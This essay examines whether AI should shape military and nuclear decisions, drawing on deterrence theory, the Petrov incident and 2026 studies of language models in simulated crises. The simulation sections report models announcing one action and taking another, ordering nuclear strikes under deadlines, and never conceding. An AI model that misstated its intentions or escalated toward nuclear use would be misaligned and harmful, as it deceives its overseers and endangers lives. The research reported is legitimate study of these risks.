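The guard at the barrier has an order to interpret. The general who posted him had less guidance, and the government that decided to fight had even less. No rule sets how many lives a province is worth or how long to wait before answering an ultimatum, so these decisions depend heavily on what the people who make them want and fear. A machine that wants and fears nothing might make them better or worse. It might also make them so differently that an opponent could no longer predict what it would do.

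### Strategy as a product of evolution

Kenneth Payne, who traced American decisions about Vietnam to leaders' concern for their standing, argued in his 2018 book *Strategy, Evolution, and War* that AI will change strategy because machines don't share the psychology behind it. Shaffer's (2019) review, which has the same title, summarises his argument. Humans needed to belong to a group as well as to dominate rivals, and they adapted to a life that included war. Emotion still drives many strategic decisions, which people justify with reasons afterwards. AI could change the kind of mind that decides how to use weapons, because it is a technology for making decisions, whereas earlier weapons, from the Greek infantryman's shield to the nuclear bomb, left those decisions to humans.

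In a 2021 interview for the Carnegie Council, Payne expected machines to take over tactical decisions first, such as how to fly a fighter, and perhaps later a commander's decisions, such as bringing up reserves. He thought people would keep a role in strategy for the rest of his lifetime, because strategy depends on questions that are hard for machines to answer, such as what the enemy intends, how hard it will fight to keep what it has, and what we ourselves want.

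Shaffer calls the book highly speculative, and Payne admits that it is. It predicts only that machines will decide differently from people, not necessarily worse, since a human leader may prolong a war to avoid humiliation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) says that the emotions machines lack shape human judgment for better and for worse. Language models complicate the thesis further, since they learned strategy from people who had those emotions.

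### Whether command needs a human mind

Gerras and Hill doubt that war gives officers the practice that expert intuition needs. They also deny that our evolutionary history gives us an advantage over machines. Gut feelings help us notice danger, but they also lead us to believe that the earth is flat and that attractive people are cleverer than others. Gerras and Hill also reject the argument that AI can't compete with people because it didn't evolve as they did. In their view, what matters is whether a machine achieves our goals, however it does so. They set aside the belief that humans have spiritual access to the truth, because no test could count against it. They want armed forces to treat human superiority as a theory and test it, but they don't claim that machines already command better than people.

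This is a good answer to arguments based on the origins of human judgment, but the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay based their 2022 argument on what a decision consists of. They argued that machine learning makes prediction easy, but a decision also needs somebody to determine what the possible outcomes are worth, which they call judgment.

Suppose a general must decide tonight whether to blow up a bridge. His software estimates a 70 percent chance that the enemy will arrive by dawn. Letting the enemy cross would do 50 units of harm, and losing the bridge would do his own army 30. Leaving the bridge standing has an expected harm of 0.7 × 50 = 35, which is more than 30, so he should destroy it. But if thousands of refugees need the bridge tomorrow and he counts stranding them as another 30, destroying it does 60 units of harm. He should then leave it standing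 even if the software's estimate rises to 100 percent. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that better prediction makes human judgment more valuable. They expect AI to help most in work with good data and agreed aims, such as supply, and least in command.

A language model will also readily produce a figure for the refugees. It was trained on a great deal of writing about them, and its figure may be no worse than the general's. But it has no authority to set one on behalf of the country, which is a strong reason for a person to decide even if the machine would judge well.

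Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that machine learning works by induction, extending patterns in past data, whereas command needs abduction, finding the best explanation of an unfamiliar situation. If an enemy radio network falls silent, the enemy may have retreated, lost power or imposed silence before an attack. Past wars won't show which of these happened, because the next war will differ from them. Hunter and Bowen conclude that no amount of data or computing power would make AI fit for command.

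Their argument fits programs that only find regularities in records. It applies less clearly to language models, since a current model can list all three explanations and suggest sending a patrol to find out. In one of Payne's simulated crises, a model went further and distinguished its opponent's real resolve from the opponent's dishonest signals. Wars are few and unlike each other, which remains a serious difficulty for machines, but generals face it too.

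James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, analyzes command using the American fighter pilot John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Armies hope AI will help them complete this cycle faster than the enemy, but Johnson argues that orienting, or making sense of what one sees, draws on emotion and experience that machines lack. He also doubts that limiting AI to tactical decisions would protect strategic ones, because fast tactical decisions have strategic effects. For example, if two automated patrol boats exchanged fire in a disputed strait, they could start a crisis that neither country's president chose.

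### Why deterrence relies on fear

A state deters an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than he could gain. Between two nuclear powers, a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because a government that destroys its enemy's cities will probably lose its own. Thomas Schelling's solution, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), was a threat that leaves something to chance. A government can do something that might start a nuclear war by accident, and keep doing it until the other side gives way, without having to claim that it would choose war. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together on a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving about near the edge, where he might slip.

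Suppose states A and B both claim an island worth 50 to A and 20 to B, and each counts nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. A sends warships into waters where a collision could lead to war. B should give up the island if the risk of war is above 20/1,000, or 2 percent, while A should accept a risk of up to 5 percent. A 3 percent risk is therefore enough to make B back down but still acceptable to A. If B hesitates, a 3 percent risk each day adds up to 26 percent over ten days.

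Now let machines decide, and suppose that they count nuclear war as a loss of only 100.

| Who decides | Risk above which B gives way | Highest risk A will run |
|---|---|---|
| People on both sides | 2% | 5% |
| People for A, a machine for B | 20% | 5% |
| Machines on both sides | 20% | 50% |

If only B uses such a machine, A's threats don't work and A loses the island. If both sides use one, A can still win, but only by running a risk of nuclear war above 20 percent. Unlike the convoy commander's secret drawing of lots, this risk works only if the opponent notices it and cares about it.

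In this example, the danger comes from how much weight a machine gives to its country's destruction. A machine with no wish to live that counted that destruction as 1,000 would back down at 2 percent, exactly as frightened leaders do. This counters a common worry, expressed in TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, that deterrence assumed leaders who feared extinction would not launch first, whereas a machine treats extinction as just another parameter.

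Another advantage of fear is that everyone knows about it. Americans and Russians could each assume that the other side's leaders wanted to live and had families. Nobody can inspect a foreign government's machine to see how much weight it gives to avoiding war, and that government has a reason to pretend the weight is low, because a low weight won B the island. If the weight were secretly high, B's machine would be deterred, but nobody in A would know.

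Some strategists see an advantage in removing fear. If a machine will retaliate automatically, an attacker can't hope that the survivors will lose their nerve. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automating nuclear threats may make them more credible, and James Johnson made a similar point about AI to reporters. But such a system can't have second thoughts about a false alarm either. Payne also described a RAND Corporation war game in which human players had to imagine that both sides relied on autonomous systems. As he remembered it, each side assumed that the other's machines would escalate, so each hurried to escalate first.

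### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, where a computer interpreted signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that an American missile was on its way, then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Petrov had a few minutes to report. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of rockets.

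He could not have launched anything himself. If he had reported an attack, his superiors and then the Soviet leaders would have had to decide what to do, and they might have waited too. But his decision removed a step towards war. People have attributed it to his fear, his judgment and his distrust of the computer.

He was certainly afraid. He later recalled that he could not move at first and felt as if he were sitting on a hot frying pan. But fear could have pushed him either way, since an officer may dread both starting a war by mistake and letting his country be destroyed. The reasoning behind his judgment is easier to identify. He expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had been rushed into service, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

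Some invented numbers show how these two considerations combine. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any one night was 1 in 10,000, that the satellites would detect any attack, and that only 1 attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while a false alarm would always show just a few. The table gives the chance that the alarm was real.

| | Officer who trusts the system (one false alarm in a million nights) | Officer who doubts it (one in a thousand nights) |
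|---|---|---|
| Ignores the number of missiles | 99% | 9% |
| Takes the number into account | 50% | 0.1% |

Neither consideration alone makes the officer confident. Petrov said afterwards that he thought the chances were about even, so he took a gamble that the other evidence only partly supported. He also thought his civilian training had helped, and that colleagues who had been soldiers all their lives would have reported an attack. If so, the result depended on whose shift it was, which is an alarming example of noise in human judgment.

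A program with a realistic estimate of its own false-alarm rate and some information about how wars begin could have done the same calculation without fear. The Soviet computer did not allow for the chance that its warning was false, and a second computer that accepted the first one's output would have passed the warning on. Petrov's own account, given years later, therefore supports the case for judgment and doubt better than the case for fear, though it doesn't rule out that fear made him look for reasons to doubt.

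### Three models in simulated crises

In his 2026 simulation, Payne put three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in the position of the leaders whom Petrov would have warned. In each game, the players led two invented nuclear powers, one with better technology and more warheads, the other with a larger army. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

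Each turn had several steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's honesty.
2. It predicted what the opponent would do next.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The opponent was choosing at the same time.

The models chose actions from a ladder of 30 rungs, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions, invasion and limited nuclear strikes to an all-out attack on cities. They received a description of each rung but not its number. Actions on the nuclear rungs had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which moved the action up one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident was told that it was one.

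In one scenario, which closely resembled Petrov's night, the models were told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Claude, playing against Gemini, began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It reasoned that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. It later escalated and won. In another game of the same scenario, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. Claude's opening move shows that a system can doubt a warning without being afraid, at least on paper.

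| Model | Games in which it reached limited nuclear use or a higher rung | Wins against rivals without a deadline | Wins against rivals with a deadline | Turns in which its action matched its announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% |

Payne describes the first column as tactical nuclear use, but it also appears to include some rungs above limited use that are only threats, such as a demand for surrender with missiles aimed at cities. The share of games with an actual nuclear strike may therefore be lower than the column shows.

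Eight rungs were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest choice any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of actions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior most. In games without a deadline it was restrained, its rivals learned to exploit this, and it lost every time. When there was a deadline, it escalated to at least limited nuclear use in every game. In a contest over minerals, whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, noted that it would have no later chance to recover, and ordered a limited nuclear strike, after which it won the game.

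Three games included an all-out nuclear attack. Gemini chose one deliberately. The other two happened when the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's choices, which were a final warning, one rung below all-out war, in one game and several strikes on military targets, three rungs below, in the other. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, complains that the public instead heard about bloodthirsty machines that were keener on nuclear war than people. GPT-5.2 is still partly responsible for the accidents because it chose to use or threaten nuclear weapons in a setting where such choices can go wrong, just as Schelling's climber is partly responsible for his fall because he chose to stand near the edge.

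Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability a strategic asset. Richard Nixon had a similar idea when he hoped that the North Vietnamese would think him mad enough to do anything. Some of Gemini's behavior came from the instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. But all three models played that leader, and Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns, compared with 14 percent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. Gemini lost eight of its twelve games against rival models. A mixed strategy needs the right probabilities, and nothing suggests that Gemini had calculated any.

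### Why the models escalated

Payne offers two explanations for the models' readiness to cross the nuclear threshold. The models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, or people may be less restrained than we think. We have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and luck, rather than a firm taboo, may explain why no crisis between great powers has ended in their use.

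His experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because no people played the same game and he didn't vary anything resembling a drive. GPT-5.2 was incapable of fear both when it was losing patiently and when it was ordering nuclear strikes, so lack of fear alone can't explain the difference. Fear might still have held a person back under the same deadline. Testing this would require giving human players the same instructions and deadline, though they too would know that nobody was going to die.

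The rules are a simpler explanation. Every game had a winner and a loser, and the side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. A deadline made this worse, because nothing happened after the last turn. The leader faced no retaliation and did not have to deal with the deaths or govern what was left. In that sense, the way the game ended left players with nothing to lose, whether they were machines or people.

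The scenarios with deadlines also contained stronger language. One included a statement to the players that all options must be considered if the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' narratives.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found some evidence that rules matter. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with AI players that set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

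They ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results. They propose running a few hundred games with one fixed model to separate the two effects. But if the pattern holds, it counts against any simple claim that machines escalate because they have no fear, since Red was equally fearless in all three versions.

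Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suggest an explanation in the models' training data instead. The classic books on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer explain how to accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would then learn the exaggerated threats but not the doubts. This is plausible and could explain why no model ever conceded anything, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different books.

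Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence about models, and that we should still expect nuclear crises to be between people. League and Dawson agree that such games are weak evidence of how people would fight. But they expect people and AI to make future decisions together, which would make the models' habits worth knowing.

### Single questions and human experts

In August 2026 a much larger test gave less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, again including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In half of them, a real nuclear power faced a crisis and had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. In these scenarios, each model recommended a nuclear threat in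 8 to 22 percent of its answers and the use of a nuclear weapon in fewer than 2 percent.

The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because a game gives a model many chances to use a nuclear weapon and a single question gives it only one. If a model used one on 2 percent of turns, with each turn independent, it would do so in about 28 percent of games that lasted 16 turns, the average length of Payne's. That is still well below GPT-5.2's 64 percent. The rest of the gap probably arises because the games add an opponent, a score and a clock, and because Payne's figure appears to count threats.

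The models' answers also varied between runs. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the questions about escalation. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, now in a newer version, was the most consistent of the eight models but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, though it did so in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

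The country the models were advising affected their answers more than any added warning about national survival. When the models advised North Korea, 31 percent of their answers were nuclear threats or strikes, compared with 10 percent for the United States in the same situations. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, which the models often mentioned. A president would still be uncomfortable to learn that his own system expected one neighbour to threaten or use nuclear weapons three times as readily as another because of its name.

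Jensen and colleagues had no human experts answer their questions, so the benchmark can't show whether people would threaten nuclear force more or less often than the models. The best-known comparison with experts is older, from a 2024 report by Max Lamparth and colleagues. They had 214 national-security experts play a war game about a crisis between the United States and China, and simulated the same game with OpenAI models that are now long out of date. The models made many of the same broad choices as the experts but differed on particular actions, and they could be more aggressive. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its decisions.

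That last result is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about people by simulating them, since a real team of pacifists would presumably behave differently from a team of sociopaths. But the game had no nuclear options, so we can't use it to judge whether experts would have held back in Payne's crises.

### Going to war on a machine's advice

Governments may rely on AI when deciding whether to start a war long before they let it fight one alone. Suppose a decision-support system estimates a 70 percent chance of an invasion within two days. A president who may be able to strike first has to judge whether 70 percent is enough, whether the system has mistaken a military exercise for preparations for an invasion, and what the consequences of a mistake would be. The political theorist Toni Erskine has warned that such systems could weaken restraint even if a person always makes the decision.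 A leader who feels that the machine has already made the judgment may feel less responsible for the war.

The system's forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If the president calls up reservists because of the 70 percent, the other country's system will detect the call-up and raise its own estimate. European governments escalated this way in July 1914 without computers. Software could shorten the process from weeks to hours, leaving less time for someone to ask what the other side is afraid of.

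Reliance on machines could also leave commanders out of practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor warned in 2013 that military robots might lead to moral deskilling, because people acquire judgment by using it. Thirty years earlier the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had noticed a similar problem in factories and cockpits. Automation takes over the easy cases, so the operator gets less practice and then has to handle the hardest ones. If an officer used to decide 200 requests for artillery fire a year and software now settles 95 percent of them, she will decide only ten difficult requests a year.

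The worry that AI will deprive people of practice in making decisions is more convincing for a captain than for a president. No living leader has practised deciding whether to start a nuclear war, so AI can't take that experience away. But generals and ministers bring habits of judgment from earlier jobs, which software will change first. Training could replace some of the lost practice. A simulator can give an officer more hard cases in a week than a career used to, with immediate feedback, if its designers know which answers were right.

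### Who may order a launch

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and according to Jensen and colleagues, all of them except Israel and North Korea have made some kind of statement that a nuclear launch will stay a human decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in November 2024. These are political statements, and inspectors cannot check what software another country runs in its nuclear command centers.

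The principle also leaves room for AI to influence nuclear decisions. Payne notes that nobody is proposing to let language models make those decisions, but expects AI to affect them through intelligence assessments and crisis communication. These governments would consider a president in control if only the president could order a launch, even if a model had assessed the warning, predicted the enemy's reply and drawn up the options. In 1983 there were people at every stage of the Soviet system, and the danger still came from the computer output they received.

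Keeping a person in control protects against a false alarm only if that person has the time, information and authority to reject it. Petrov had a few minutes and some knowledge of how the satellites worked. A president reading a model's recommendation may not know that the same model would have given different advice if asked again.
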